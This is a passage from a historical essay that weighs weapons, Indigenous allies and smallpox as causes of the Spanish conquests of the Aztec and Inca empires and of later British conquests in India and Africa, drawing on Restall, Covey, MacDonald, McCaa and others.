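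The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan, where they stayed for about eight months. According to most accounts, Cortés held him prisoner for much of that time, though Restall thinks Moctezuma remained in charge. In 1520 Cortés left for the coast to confront a Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to stop him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors, so he returned with more Spaniards than he had first brought inland. While he was away, his men in the capital massacred Aztec nobles in the Great Temple, and the city rose against them.

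By the end of June they were running out of powder, food and water, and Moctezuma was dead. They decided to leave by night along a causeway across the lake. The Mexica had broken the bridges over its gaps, so the Spaniards built a portable one of timber. The soldier Bernal Díaz, in a passage reprinted in Fitch's *La Noche Triste the Night of Sorrows* (2004), recalls that 400 Tlaxcalans and 150 Spaniards were assigned to carry and guard it, while another 200 Tlaxcalans and 50 Spaniards hauled the cannon. Lookouts raised the alarm, and canoes filled the lake. The Mexica seized the bridge, horses slipped in the rain, and bodies and baggage filled the gap. Díaz describes fighting along the causeway with water on one side and rooftops on the other, from which the Mexica could throw stones and darts. Horsemen could not charge the canoes, and swordsmen could hit only people who came within reach.

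Cortés reported that 150 Spaniards, 45 horses and 2,000 allies died, according to Fitch's *Cortes on La Noche Triste or the Night of Sorrows* (2004). He also lost all his artillery. His count of Spanish dead is probably too low, since he was reporting a disaster to his king and Díaz's account implies that he lost most of his soldiers.

The Spaniards had the same steel and horses that night as in their victories, so those weapons did not guarantee victory. The defeat also counts against a simple version of the ally view, because thousands of Tlaxcalans were in the city with the Spaniards. Neither group could control the lake, and the people along much of its shore still sided with the Aztecs.

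The survivors struggled back toward Tlaxcala. Fitch's *The Reconquest of Mexico* (2004) relates that people near the border at first made them pay in gold for food and water. Their position improved only when Tlaxcala's leaders came to meet them. The leaders could have killed or abandoned the Spaniards, and Cortés probably got a second chance only because they took his men in.

### The siege of 1521

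Cortés told the chiefs of Tlaxcala that Tenochtitlan could not fall without ships. In his third letter to the Spanish king, which Francis MacNutt translated in *Letters of Cortes* (1908), he describes how carpenters in Tlaxcala made the parts for 13 brigantines, small vessels with sails and oars. They used iron, sails and tackle from the coast. Porters carried the parts over the mountains to Texcoco, a city near the lake, where 8,000 local people worked every day for fifty days to dig a canal more than 12 feet deep for launching the ships. That is 400,000 days of labor, at a time when Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards.

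Texcoco, the second city of the Aztec Empire, changed sides. Restall attributes this to powerful local families, who made a new alliance with Tlaxcala. In Learn's article, Carballo calls Texcoco's cooperation essential because the Spaniards could not have brought European naval warfare to the lake without it.

More Spaniards also arrived by sea. In December 1520 Cortés had only 40 horsemen, 550 foot soldiers, eight or nine field guns and very little powder. By 28 April 1521 he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and musketeers, more than 700 other foot soldiers and 18 guns. He divided the land army among three captains and commanded the ships himself.

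| Captain | Horsemen | Crossbowmen and musketeers | Other Spanish foot soldiers | Local allies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedro de Alvarado | 30 | 18 | 150 | More than 25,000 |
| Cristóbal de Olid | 30 | 18 | 160 | More than 20,000 |
| Gonzalo de Sandoval | 24 | 19 | 150 | More than 30,000 |

Including the roughly 300 men on the brigantines, about 900 Spaniards took part alongside at least 75,000 allies, so Spaniards made up a little over 1 percent of the army. Cortés was estimating, and he tended to give large round numbers. But even if he exaggerated the number of allies tenfold, they still outnumbered the Spaniards by about eight to one.

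The brigantines were effective at once. More than 500 canoes came out to meet them, according to Fitch's *Cortes Begins to Retake Tenochtitlan with Brigantines* (2004). A favorable wind rose, and the ships ran into the canoes, broke up many and chased the rest back to the city. Cortés called the brigantines "the key of the whole war". They could sail beside a causeway and protect the soldiers on it, which nobody had been able to do in June 1520. Later he sent six to patrol day and night, and they caught canoes carrying water, maize and fruit into Tenochtitlan.

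Even so, the siege lasted more than two months, until the city fell on 13 August 1521. The defenders reopened the gaps in the causeways overnight. One morning's fight to retake them lasted from eight until one and used up all the Spaniards' arrows and shot (Fitch, *Cortes Explains Why Spaniards Cannot Stay in Tenochtitlan Overnight*, 2004). In one defeat the attackers lost 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than 1,000 allies (Fitch, *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards*, 2004). At least 25 allies died for every Spaniard, which suggests that the allies were doing much of the fighting and not just carrying supplies.

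Apart from the ships, Cortés had much the same kinds of weapons in the summer of 1521 as in June 1520. The larger changes were that he had several times as many allies and a friendly city near the shore, and that smallpox had killed many of the defenders. Because these changes came together, we cannot tell how the siege would have gone with only some of them. The ships depended on Spaniards who knew how to build and sail them, and on local people who carried them over the mountains and dug the canal.

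Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for nearly sixty years without Spanish help, and was losing. Two years after the Spaniards arrived, Tenochtitlan was in ruins. The Indigenous allies must therefore have needed something the Spaniards brought, at least to win so quickly. Spanish weapons are the obvious candidate, but the Spaniards also brought smallpox and gave cities like Texcoco a reason to reconsider which side to be on.

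### Cajamarca, 1532

The Inca Empire was fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived. The ruler Huayna Capac had died, perhaps in an epidemic, and his son Huascar had taken the throne in Cuzco. Another son, Atahualpa, stayed in Quito, in the north, as Sheppard recounts in *The Inca Civil War*. Atahualpa's commanders had just defeated and captured Huascar near Cuzco when Atahualpa met the Spaniards at Cajamarca.

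Covey, in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, denies that the meeting on 16 November 1532 was a battle, though the popular version is that a handful of Spaniards beat an army. Pizarro and Atahualpa had been exchanging messages, and the Spaniards had offered to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies. Atahualpa accepted an invitation to meet Pizarro in the town square. He came in a litter, with attendants who sang and swept the road in front of him. A few people in the procession had slings, but his bodyguard was unarmed, and his veteran soldiers were not with him. The Spaniards had placed their cannon on a platform in the square and hidden horsemen in the buildings around it. A friar spoke to Atahualpa about Christianity, and Atahualpa rejected the friar's book. Pizarro then gave the signal, and his men killed the litter-bearers, seized Atahualpa and massacred everyone who could not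 get out of the square.

If Covey is right that the bodyguard had no weapons, Hoffman's figures for Cajamarca are very weak evidence of how Spaniards would do against an Inca army. Steel and horses still made the trap far deadlier, and the Spaniards might not have risked it without them. Even with them, the Spaniards were terrified, and one witness remembered men wetting themselves the night before.

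The Spaniards did not think they had conquered an empire either. Holding nobles for ransom was a familiar way to make money. Spanish forces captured the king of France in 1525 and took the surrender of the pope in 1527, and they freed both after getting concessions and large payments. Pizarro demanded a roomful of gold and two of silver, and let Atahualpa hold court in the meantime. After receiving the treasure, he had Atahualpa executed anyway and chose an Inca prince as the next ruler.

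That choice mattered because many Inca nobles saw Atahualpa as a rebel. Covey argues that Pizarro killed him partly to crown someone these nobles would accept. The Spaniards occupied Cuzco in November 1533. Manco Inca, another prince who became ruler with their support, fought beside them against Atahualpa's general Quisquis. For the first few years, the Spaniards joined one side of the Inca civil war more than they replaced the Inca government.

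### Manco Inca's rising, 1536

Manco later turned against the Spaniards and besieged them in Cuzco. The siege was a much harder test of Spanish weapons than Cajamarca had been. His army may have reached 200,000 men, according to HistoryNet's account of the siege. About 80 of the Spaniards in the city had horses. The Spaniards also had with them some African slaves and roughly 500 allies from the Cañari and Chachapoya, two peoples the Incas had conquered.

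Manco had seen Spanish cavalry in action and had prepared for it. His men dug pits, flooded fields, blocked streets with wicker barricades and threw bolas, stones joined by a cord that wrapped around a horse's legs. The main attack began on 6 May. Slingers set fire to the city's thatched roofs with red-hot stones wrapped in cotton, and the Spaniards retreated to two stone buildings near the main square. When warriors pushed a wall over onto a group of horsemen, the Spaniards' local allies fought off the attackers and pulled the men out. The Spaniards and their allies later used ladders to storm Saqsaywaman, the fortress above the city. The assault began at night and continued until the defenders ran out of water, stones and arrows.

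By then perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 Incas had died, along with about 35 Spaniards and two African slaves. Nobody recorded how many of the Spaniards' local allies died. Counting only the Spanish dead gives a loss ratio of between 57 and 114 to one, which is too high because it leaves out the allied dead.

Cuzco is still better evidence for the importance of weapons than anything in Mexico. At Tenochtitlan there were more than 80 allies for each Spaniard, but at Cuzco there were fewer than three. Such a small force probably could not have lasted a year without steel, armor and horses. Inca soldiers were mostly farmers on temporary service and were reluctant to fight at night, which helped the Spaniards. But neither weakness is likely to have offset a numerical advantage of well over a hundred to one.

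The fighting around Lima was apparently different. Manco sent another army there, and archaeologists have since studied skeletons from two cemeteries nearby. In *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?*, Pringle (2010) reports that many of these people probably died in the siege. Some had injuries from European weapons, including a war hammer and possibly a gun. But most skull injuries from around the time of death came from blunt blows, probably from Native clubs and maces. If the dating is right, Andean allies did much of the killing at Lima. The researchers found no sword cuts, which is surprising if steel swords won the war. However, a thrust to the stomach can kill without marking a bone.

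Manco failed to retake either city and withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains northwest of Cuzco, where his successors held out until 1572. Dyck, summarizing Covey's *Inca Apocalypse*, notes that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The technology gap was therefore already narrowing.

### Steel, horses and guns

Almost everyone who credits weapons with these victories agrees that guns contributed little. Jared Diamond writes in *Horses and Guns*, an extract from *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), that Pizarro had only a dozen harquebuses. The guns frightened people when fired, but Diamond thinks swords, lances and daggers were far more important. Quilted armor did not stop a steel blade, and a club rarely killed a man in a steel helmet.

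Restall agrees about the sword. In a passage of *Seven Myths* reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he writes that harquebuses would not fire in humid weather and that soldiers could hardly move cannon without roads. He values the steel sword more than a horse, a gun and a war dog put together. It was long enough to reach a man with a shorter weapon, and an armored Spaniard could use it for hours. The military historian John Guilmartin, whom Restall quotes, argues that the Spaniards' other advantages worked only because they could win hand to hand.

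The *Military History* article gives steel less credit. It points out that obsidian, the volcanic glass in Mexican swords, was sharper than steel, that Tlaxcalans reportedly beheaded horses with one blow, and that many Spaniards swapped their armor for Mexican cotton armor. It gives most of the credit to crossbows, harquebuses and light cannon, which broke up attacks before the attackers got close. This disagreement is partly about different kinds of fighting. Missiles saved Cortés when he was defending a position against the Tlaxcalans, but at Cuzco and on the causeways people often fought hand to hand.

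The importance of horses is also disputed. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), his Times Higher Education review of *Seven Myths*, Samuel Edgerton complains that Restall badly underrates the mounted lancer, whom he compares to a Soviet tank of the Second World War. The comparison is reasonable on open ground. Cortés writes that about fifteen horsemen and a force of Tlaxcalans trapped a body of warriors near Xochimilco and killed more than 500 of them, and the defenders of Cuzco relied heavily on their cavalry. But Edgerton goes too far in claiming that Indigenous armies had no effective defense. The Tlaxcalans killed two horses in their first skirmish with Cortés, and Manco's pits, barricades and bolas all worked to some extent. Cavalry was also of little use in Tenochtitlan, which was built on a lake.

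Restall accepts that weapons mattered. He rejects the idea that they explain everything, which SuperSummary quotes him as calling a modern version of "the old superiority myth". He names disease, Native disunity and Spanish steel as the main causes, and thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. All three therefore decided the outcome, in the sense of "decide" used here. On this point he is closer to Diamond and Hoffman than his criticism of the popular story suggests.

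The best evidence that steel was not sufficient comes from less famous expeditions. Restall observes that more Spanish expeditions failed than succeeded, and cites the first attempts to conquer Yucatán and the mountains of northern Oaxaca. Cortés mentions that local people had routed a Spanish captain at the Pánuco River in 1520. The Spaniards on these failed expeditions presumably had much the same swords as Cortés's men. Restall explains the successes by arguing that steel kept Spaniards alive long enough for their allies to rescue them. This fits both the flight from Tenochtitlan and the fight in the streets of Cuzco.

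### Why local powers joined, and why the Spaniards ended up in charge

Subjects of the Aztec Empire could change sides easily. A defeated city had to pay tribute but usually kept its own ruler and soldiers, so the ruler could take his army elsewhere when the empire looked weak. The people of Xochimilco and several Otomí towns waited until the siege of Tenochtitlan was going badly for the Mexica before they came to Cortés and apologized for being late, according to Fitch's *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies and Strategizes How Best to Deploy* (2004). Some of Cortés's allies at Coyoacán rebelled during the siege and joined the Mexica, according to the American Historical Association's *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*.

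Even one or two Spaniards could be useful to a state with local enemies. Cortés sent two men to Chinantla, south of the Aztec heartland, and heard nothing from them for almost a year. Meanwhile, the people there made one of the men, a young soldier, their captain, and fought under him against the Aztecs' allies, usually winning.

None of these people had reason to think they were helping to found a Spanish colony. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican empires ruled indirectly, taxing subject cities and demanding obedience without trying to run their politics, religion or economies. The Tlaxcalans probably expected a similar arrangement under the Spaniards, with a better position for themselves than before, but Spain intended to rule directly.

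The Spaniards also gained political authority before they won the war. In December 1520, after smallpox had killed many of Cholula's lords, the city asked Cortés to approve their successors. Days later the Tlaxcalans told him that their lord Maxixcatl had also died, and asked him to recognize Maxixcatl's son, who was twelve or thirteen. A new ruler presumably wanted Cortés's approval because it helped against rivals at home. But every such request made the Spaniards the arbiters of others' disputes, a position no single ally held.

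Spain could also keep sending people. The *Military History* article estimates that later landings multiplied the number of Spaniards in Mexico perhaps eightfold, although about half of them died. Tlaxcala could raise far more soldiers than Cortés in 1521, but it could get ships, horses and steel only through the Spaniards. To drive the Spaniards out after the siege, the Tlaxcalans would have needed help from cities they had just been fighting, and would have had to be ready for the next fleet. The article calls the fall of Tenochtitlan a Tlaxcalan victory, which is reasonable for the siege but misleading about who controlled Mexico afterward.

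In return for their help, the Tlaxcalans kept a partly self-governing "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, and they sent the Crown a painted record of their services with a request to be excused from tribute, according to the Benson Latin American Collection's *Invasion of Mexico*. Such records are biased. One Tlaxcalan history shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys and other food in 1519 but leaves out the fighting. A map by the Otomí, who lived on Tlaxcala's northern border and met the Spaniards first, shows horsemen beheading people.

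Fighting continued elsewhere for generations. The Spaniards took decades to defeat the Chichimecs of northern Mexico and did not conquer the last Maya city-states until the end of the seventeenth century. Tlaxcalans kept serving in Spanish campaigns, from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

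## The view that local ties and divided opponents decided the conquests in India and Africa

In *Networks of Domination*, Paul MacDonald (2014) argues that local allies mattered just as much in the nineteenth century, when European weapons were far better. He argues that European states did best where they could recruit local people and exploit divisions among the leaders of the societies they invaded, and he tests this on British campaigns in India, southern Africa and Nigeria. MacDonald was surprised by how little even military historians had written about the fighting itself. Most of them preferred to study wars between regular armies.

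### What better weapons leave unexplained

MacDonald asks why some conquests were easy and others ruinous, which a thesis that predicts success everywhere cannot explain. He also thinks the European advantage was smaller in practice than it appears. According to Adria Lawrence's review in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, he points out that governments kept their best regiments and equipment in Europe. The troops they sent had to travel enormous distances and fight on unfamiliar ground against people who knew it well and often used guerrilla tactics.

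Another possible explanation is that some governments tried harder than others. MacDonald replies that political will depends partly on how a war is going. Ministers become enthusiastic about an easy campaign and lose interest in an expensive one, so a government may be half-hearted because its conquest is failing.

MacDonald's objection to the superiority thesis works only if the technology gap was much the same everywhere, but some opponents had spears and others had modern rifles. If the gap is measured separately for each war, the thesis predicts hard fighting where the gap was small. Peter Liberman, another reviewer, explains Ethiopia's victory over Italy this way. To refute this version of the thesis, MacDonald needs cases in which the weapons stayed the same but the difficulty of conquest changed.

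The outcomes also varied much less than the costs. Harvey (2020), in *Technological Resistance*, a thesis on West African armies, notes that Ethiopia was the only African state to completely defeat a European attempt at conquest. Elsewhere, successful resistance meant delaying the invaders. If nearly every invasion of Africa eventually succeeded, then an advantage that nearly every invader had is a plausible explanation, though it cannot explain why one kingdom fell in a month and another held out for years.

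### The two kinds of ties

MacDonald's theory has two variables. One is the strength of the conqueror's existing ties with local elites, such as rulers, nobles, chiefs and big merchants. The other is the strength of the ties among those elites. A tie can be economic, political or cultural. It is strong if the two sides exchange a lot, both give as well as receive, and they do so often or over a long time. Ties are dense if they connect many of the important people.

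| | Local elites have few ties with one another | Local elites have many ties with one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Conqueror has many ties with them** | Easiest conquest: reliable allies, and opponents who cannot combine | Intermediate: some allies, but opponents who can organize |
| **Conqueror has few ties with them** | Intermediate: opponents who cannot combine, but few reliable allies | Hardest conquest: no dependable help, and united resistance |

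The theory predicts most clearly that conquest should be easiest when the invader has local ties and its opponents are divided, and hardest when it lacks ties and they are united. Mixed cases should fall somewhere in between, but the theory does not settle whether lacking local ties or facing united opponents is the greater obstacle. Liberman, reviewing MacDonald's evidence, concludes that the divisions mattered more.

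MacDonald argues that the useful ties are older than the conquest. An invader who arrives as a stranger can offer money, but cannot tell a reliable ally from someone who will take the money and disappear. Local leaders, in turn, have to guess whether the invader will keep its promises once it no longer needs their help. Years of profitable trade make such promises easier to believe and create habits and dependencies that people are reluctant to give up. Traders and officials generally formed these ties with no conquest in mind.

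MacDonald also suspects that small, scattered groups are especially vulnerable to punitive expeditions, while a society split into two rival blocs gives the invader a chance to support one against the other.

### How local allies help

Allies can supply soldiers, food and transport, so the invader has to ship less from home. They can also guide columns through unfamiliar country and identify who is organizing resistance. The invader can then punish those people instead of burning whole districts, a tactic that tends to make new enemies.

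They can also talk to people the invader cannot reach. MacDonald thinks trusted intermediaries were most useful for persuading undecided leaders to stay neutral and reluctant opponents to surrender. Every leader who stays out of the war makes the opposing army smaller without a fight, so a count of the soldiers who fought for the British leaves out some of the most valuable help they received.

Intermediaries remained useful after the fighting. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues describe how go-betweens gave colonial rulers local knowledge of politics, economies and revenue systems. Invaders could hardly collect taxes without knowing who owed what to whom. In British India, merchants called *banians* in Calcutta and *dubashes* in Madras had managed Europeans' private business for generations before the British governed much territory. MacDonald's later article, *Embedded authority* (2017), extends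 the argument to unequal relations between states in general. On this account, a dominant state controls a weaker one less through written rules than through informal practices and subtle manipulation, and it has to share some authority with the intermediaries it relies on.

### Who served in colonial armies

Local people made up most of many "European" armies. According to Churchill's *The River War*, Kitchener had 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian soldiers at Omdurman, so about two-thirds of the army was not British. Six of the 16 Egyptian infantry battalions were Sudanese. About 2,500 Arab irregulars, many from peoples who had suffered under the Khalifa, also fought for Kitchener on the opposite bank of the Nile.

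The proportion of local soldiers was higher in India, at about five to one. Early in 1857, roughly 230,000 Indian soldiers and 45,000 Europeans served under the British. Much of the army in Bengal then rebelled. A royal commission afterward recommended no more than two Indian soldiers for each British one in Bengal, and three in Madras and Bombay. So even after the British redesigned the army out of fear of their own troops, it was still going to be mostly Indian. Harvey observes that in West Africa, too, people who resisted the British and French fought other Africans.

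These soldiers do not fit neatly under either "weapons" or "local allies". The Tlaxcalans fought under their own lords, mostly with their own weapons. A sepoy, or Indian infantryman, drew British pay, obeyed British officers and used a British musket. To his opponents, he was part of the technology gap. The British also deliberately kept a smaller gap between their own troops' weapons and his. After 1857 they took nearly all the artillery away from Indian units and usually gave Indian regiments the rifle that British troops had just discarded. Kitchener's Egyptian and Sudanese battalions likewise carried single-shot Martini-Henrys at Omdurman, while the British battalions had magazine rifles.

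Could the British have won at Omdurman without them? Lanchester's square law, which put the effectiveness of one of Kitchener's soldiers at about 90 times that of one Mahdist, allows a rough answer. With only the 8,200 British troops facing 52,000 Mahdists, each soldier would have needed to be about 40 times as effective to win:

(52,000 / 8,200)² ≈ 40

On these numbers, the British would still have won without local soldiers, with about 1,500 casualties instead of 430, if the Mahdists had again broken off the battle after losing 25,000 men. The calculation favors the British, because the figure of 90 includes the gunboats and artillery, and because a force of 8,200 would have been easier to surround. But it suggests that local soldiers may not have decided the battle.

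The war as a whole depended heavily on local soldiers. The Egyptian army did most of the fighting and building in 1896 and 1897, as Kitchener moved up the Nile, and most of the British infantry arrived only in 1898. Without Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, Britain would have had to send several times as many of its own for three years, and probably no government would have done so. Local soldiers were even more clearly necessary for lasting control of India, because 45,000 Europeans could not have garrisoned the subcontinent.

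### India, southern Africa and Nigeria

MacDonald's three British cases are India from 1798 to 1805, southern Africa from 1842 to 1854, and Nigeria from 1884 to 1897. He compares the cases with one another and also compares British successes and failures within each, looking at three Indian states and several African chiefdoms. Much of the evidence comes from British archives. The comparisons within a case are more useful for judging the role of weapons, because British armies carried much the same muskets throughout India in 1803, whereas almost everything about the weapons changed between 1805 and the 1890s.

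India comes closest to MacDonald's easiest combination. The East India Company, the trading company that governed British territory there, had long dealt with Indian rulers, bankers and merchants, and the Mughal Empire had broken up into competing states. When the ruler of Awadh, a northern state, died in 1797, members of the royal family fought over the throne and competed for British support. The British deposed one claimant and installed another in January 1798. By 1801 they had made the new ruler sign away about half of his territory without fighting a war with Awadh.

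The Marathas, a confederacy of powerful states in western and central India, were far more dangerous, but they were also divided. In 1802 one Maratha chief drove out the Peshwa, the confederacy's nominal head, who then accepted British troops in return for protection. The British went to war with the other leading chiefs one or two at a time. But early in 1805 an army that had beaten some of the Marathas' best-equipped troops failed four times to storm the fortress of Bharatpur, whose ruler had been a British ally little more than a year before. MacDonald's argument depends on cases like this, where the same army with the same weapons got a different result, but the fortress's thick mud walls explain the failure at least as well as local ties do.

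In southern Africa, large migrations of both Africans and Europeans had created new communities with few connections to one another. Michael Neiberg, the third reviewer, compares this with India, where the British could also choose among potential allies. MacDonald finds that on the eastern frontier of the Cape Colony, inexperienced agents often could not establish the same rapport with chiefs as their predecessors had, although they had the same government and army behind them. He infers that the chiefs had trusted particular people and were not just calculating what Britain could do for them.

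However, frontier policy was also changing. *From colonial hegemonies to imperial conquest, 1840–1880* describes a colony that kept switching between slow, cheap cultural influence over the Xhosa and military conquest, which brought quicker results. Commercial interests wanted a larger British presence, partly because an army bought local goods. A chief who distrusted a new agent may have been reacting to the colony's plans rather than to the loss of an old acquaintance. Separating these explanations would require cases in which the agent changed but the policy did not.

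Nigeria is weaker evidence for MacDonald's theory. The British had few ties with many of the peoples of the Niger Delta, but Liberman points out that these peoples were divided and came under British rule anyway. This is one of the mixed combinations, so conquest there does not contradict the theory. The military superiority thesis would also predict conquest, because the British had steamers and, by the 1890s, Maxim guns. The case therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

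### Whether the ties came before the conquest

Lawrence finds the general argument persuasive but doubts that ties have to be old. As she reads the southern African and Nigerian cases, the British made some of their alliances during the conquest itself. If both sides stand to gain, they should be able to strike a bargain quickly. The Punjab, which is not one of MacDonald's cases, provides good evidence for this. The British conquered the Sikh state there in 1849, and only eight years later they recruited large numbers of Punjabi soldiers to help put down the rebellion of 1857.

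An invasion can also ruin old ties. Lawrence gives the example of Morocco, drawn from a history by Douglas Porch, where the French had worked with local leaders for years. As they came closer to annexation, the French secretly occupied an eastern town and lent the sultan money on unfavorable terms, then pressed him to give up customs rights. Moroccans who had cooperated with the French stopped trusting them. In the Niger Delta, Jaja, the ruler of the trading state of Opobo, had sent men to help the British in their war against the Asante in the 1870s, but in 1887 a British consul invited him to a meeting and deported him.

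Invaders may also have caused some of the divisions. In 1904 a Moroccan bandit named Raisuni kidnapped some Europeans and demanded control of the area around Tangier. The sultan objected that giving in would break up the country, but the French insisted, and later argued that Morocco was ungovernable and needed a protector. If conquerors create the divisions that help them, those divisions are partly a result of the invader's power, and MacDonald's two variables are not independent of each other or of the weapons.

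Lawrence also raises a measurement problem. Europeans with few local contacts often did not know how local leaders were connected, so they may have reported divisions that did not exist. A scholar who works from British archives could repeat the mistake, and societies would then look most divided where the British knew least about them.

MacDonald concedes much of this in his reply to McAllister and colleagues, accepting that leaders sometimes joined the side that seemed about to win and that European interference could worsen divisions. But he maintains that most collaborators (his word for local allies) had dealt with the Europeans long before anyone planned a conquest, and he thinks ties matter because nobody can create them on demand. He adds that interference could also reduce divisions, since a clever ruler might use foreign connections to strengthen his own position.

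MacDonald has a harder time with Lawrence's question about who collaborates. By his own account, the people most willing to help an invader are often weak or isolated at home, and so have the least to offer. They could hardly persuade their neighbors to accept foreign rule. MacDonald answers that these people can still give material help, even if their information is poor and they add no legitimacy. That is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend less on brokers and more on soldiers and supplies.

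Lawrence also suggests that unity might sometimes make conquest easier, because united leaders can agree to surrender, as the French did in 1940. She grants that MacDonald's cases include no example of this. The fall of the Inca Empire may be a partial example, since the Spaniards gained a great deal by capturing one ruler whom others obeyed.

### Trust, self-interest and the choice of cases

Liberman accepts that local allies and divided opponents made the British conquests easier, but he doubts MacDonald's account of why people were divided or willing to help. The princes of Awadh presumably knew each other very well but still fought over the throne. They lacked a common interest, and more contact would not have given them one. Liberman suspects that competition for power often kept ties weak, rather than weak ties causing the division. Societies may have held together because a ruler was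 strong enough to punish anyone who made a private deal with foreigners.

He is equally skeptical about trust. Local leaders had good reason to wonder whether the British would behave as well after taking over as they had when they were only trading, and Jaja's deportation suggests they were right to. Many may have helped the British for quick profit. Liberman admits that gaps in the sources prove little, because few of these leaders left a record of their thinking.

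MacDonald replies that information was only one part of the theory. Rulers of divided societies also lacked rewards and threats to use on their followers, and could not call on kinship or shared customs to rally them. His one piece of evidence about information is that the ruler of Awadh repeatedly complained to the British representative that he did not know what was happening outside his capital. MacDonald acknowledges that the ruler may have found it useful to seem ignorant.

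The reply makes the theory more believable but harder to test. If ties include trade, kinship, shared customs and common interests, it is hard to imagine a willing ally with no tie to the invader. Liberman's simpler explanation, that people helped when they stood to gain, fits most of the same cases.

Liberman also questions whether the three cases are typical. Only Nigeria falls within the boom of the 1880s and 1890s, which he attributes to modern rifles. India around 1800 suits a theory about local ties because the technology gap there was small, so it is weak evidence of what a column with breech-loaders could do eighty years later.

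### One cause or several

Neiberg agrees with MacDonald that people in the invaded regions shaped what happened to them, often by using the Europeans to get rid of local enemies. But he objects that the book replaces one single-cause explanation with another. MacDonald's diagrams connect individuals with solid arrows, so that a relationship either exists or does not, and Neiberg thinks real relationships were less definite. He would rather ask how technology and local ties reinforced each other. MacDonald denies that he meant to offer a single cause and calls the theory a bet that, among many influences, ties formed before the conquest matter most.

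The two men also disagree about the American Revolution, which Neiberg offers as a counterexample. The British had many supporters in North America, including southern loyalists, Canadians and several Native nations, and the colonists were deeply divided, but Britain lost. MacDonald answers with General John Burgoyne's campaign of 1777, which ended in surrender at Saratoga. Burgoyne's supplies ran short, and local militias gathered faster than he expected. Fewer loyalists joined him than he had hoped, and his Native allies left when the campaign went badly.

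The answer explains Burgoyne's defeat well, but it relies on hindsight. Before the campaign, an observer would have said that the British had strong local ties. MacDonald can say that they lacked dependable allies only because we know how those allies behaved. If ties count only when they produce help, no outcome could disprove the theory. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure ties as they stood before the fighting, using trade, treaties or marriages, and then see whether they predicted who fought for whom.

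The American case also differs from India and Africa in the opponent's weapons and outside support, though neither man makes much of this. The colonists had muskets and cannon like those of the British, and from 1778 they had a French fleet on their side. Britain's local allies were not enough against an opponent with similar weapons and a powerful supplier.

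## The view that disease decided, and where it worked against the invader

Disease killed far more people in sixteenth-century Mexico than fighting did, and some historians conclude that it also won the wars. Karen Kupperman, whom the historian David S. Jones quotes, argues that European diseases defeated the Indigenous peoples in the early years, "and not superior European technology". But disease could have killed most of the Indigenous population over about a century without deciding the campaigns of 1521 and 1532, because most of the deaths came after the Spaniards had won.

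### The smallpox epidemic of 1520

Smallpox reached Mexico with Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to stop Cortés. A judge who sailed with Narváez blamed Indigenous auxiliaries from Cuba for bringing it, while later chroniclers blamed an enslaved African. The historian Robert McCaa traces the disease's spread inland in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995).

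| Date | Epidemic | Campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–May 1520 | Smallpox breaks out near Veracruz | Spaniards are in Tenochtitlan |
| 30 June 1520 | Still spreading slowly inland | The Mexica drive the Spaniards out |
| September–October 1520 | Reaches Tenochtitlan and lasts about 60 days | Spaniards recover in Tlaxcala |
| Late November or early December 1520 | The ruler Cuitlahuac dies | Cortés prepares to return |
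| January 1521 | Many warriors are still weak | Cortés enters Texcoco unopposed |
| May–August 1521 | Outbreak in the capital long over | Siege and fall of Tenochtitlan |

The Mexica expelled the Spaniards before smallpox reached the city, and the siege began about five months after the outbreak there ended. The epidemic could therefore have decided the war only by weakening the Mexica before the siege.

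The most important death was probably Cuitlahuac's. He had succeeded Moctezuma, led the attack that drove the Spaniards out, and was trying to unite other cities against them when he died after about eighty days in power. The historian Francis Brooks, who published a skeptical study of the epidemic in 1993, denies that any source attributes the death to smallpox, and dates it to the end of August or September. The earlier date would rule out smallpox, because the disease had not yet reached the capital. McCaa replies that the Nahuatl annals of Tenochtitlan list pustules as the cause and give a later date. Brooks seems to count the eighty days from Moctezuma's death, but in the annals they run from Cuitlahuac's installation, in a month that began around September.

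### How deadly the epidemic was

Brooks calls the outbreak "a mild attack of smallpox, such as occurred in contemporary Europe". He relies on five accounts, by Cortés, his secretary Francisco López de Gómara, the soldier Bernal Díaz, and the Franciscan friars Motolinía and Sahagún. In his view, the stories of mass death go back to a history published under Motolinía's name, which compares Mexico's disasters to the ten plagues of Egypt. López de Gómara copied Motolinía, and Díaz copied López de Gómara. If so, several seemingly independent accounts come from one friar, who reached Mexico four years after the epidemic.

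McCaa began with some sympathy for this argument but rejected it after rereading the same five accounts alongside other Spanish sources and the Nahuatl annals. Copying cannot explain everything in the accounts, since Motolinía tells one story about smallpox, López de Gómara tells three, and Díaz, who was there, tells five. In August 1520, about two decades before Motolinía wrote, the judge who sailed with Narváez reported that smallpox had done great harm on the mainland. The annals of Tecamachalco, a town southeast of Puebla, record smallpox as the event of 1520 and omit the Spanish conquest.

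McCaa also found that Brooks had used a careless abridgment of Motolinía, probably made in Spain. According to the abridgment, more than half the people died in most provinces, whereas in Motolinía's fuller version half died in some provinces and somewhat fewer in others. McCaa agrees with Brooks that one-half is too high for the whole region. He thinks the true figure lay between one-tenth and one-half, perhaps about 30 percent.

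One of his best witnesses is the conquistador Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who testified in the early 1540s that measles and smallpox had killed more than a quarter of the people, and that the deaths of so many warriors and captains had shortened the war. Vázquez de Tapia was asking the Crown for a reward, so he had little reason to say that disease had killed men he would otherwise have had to fight.

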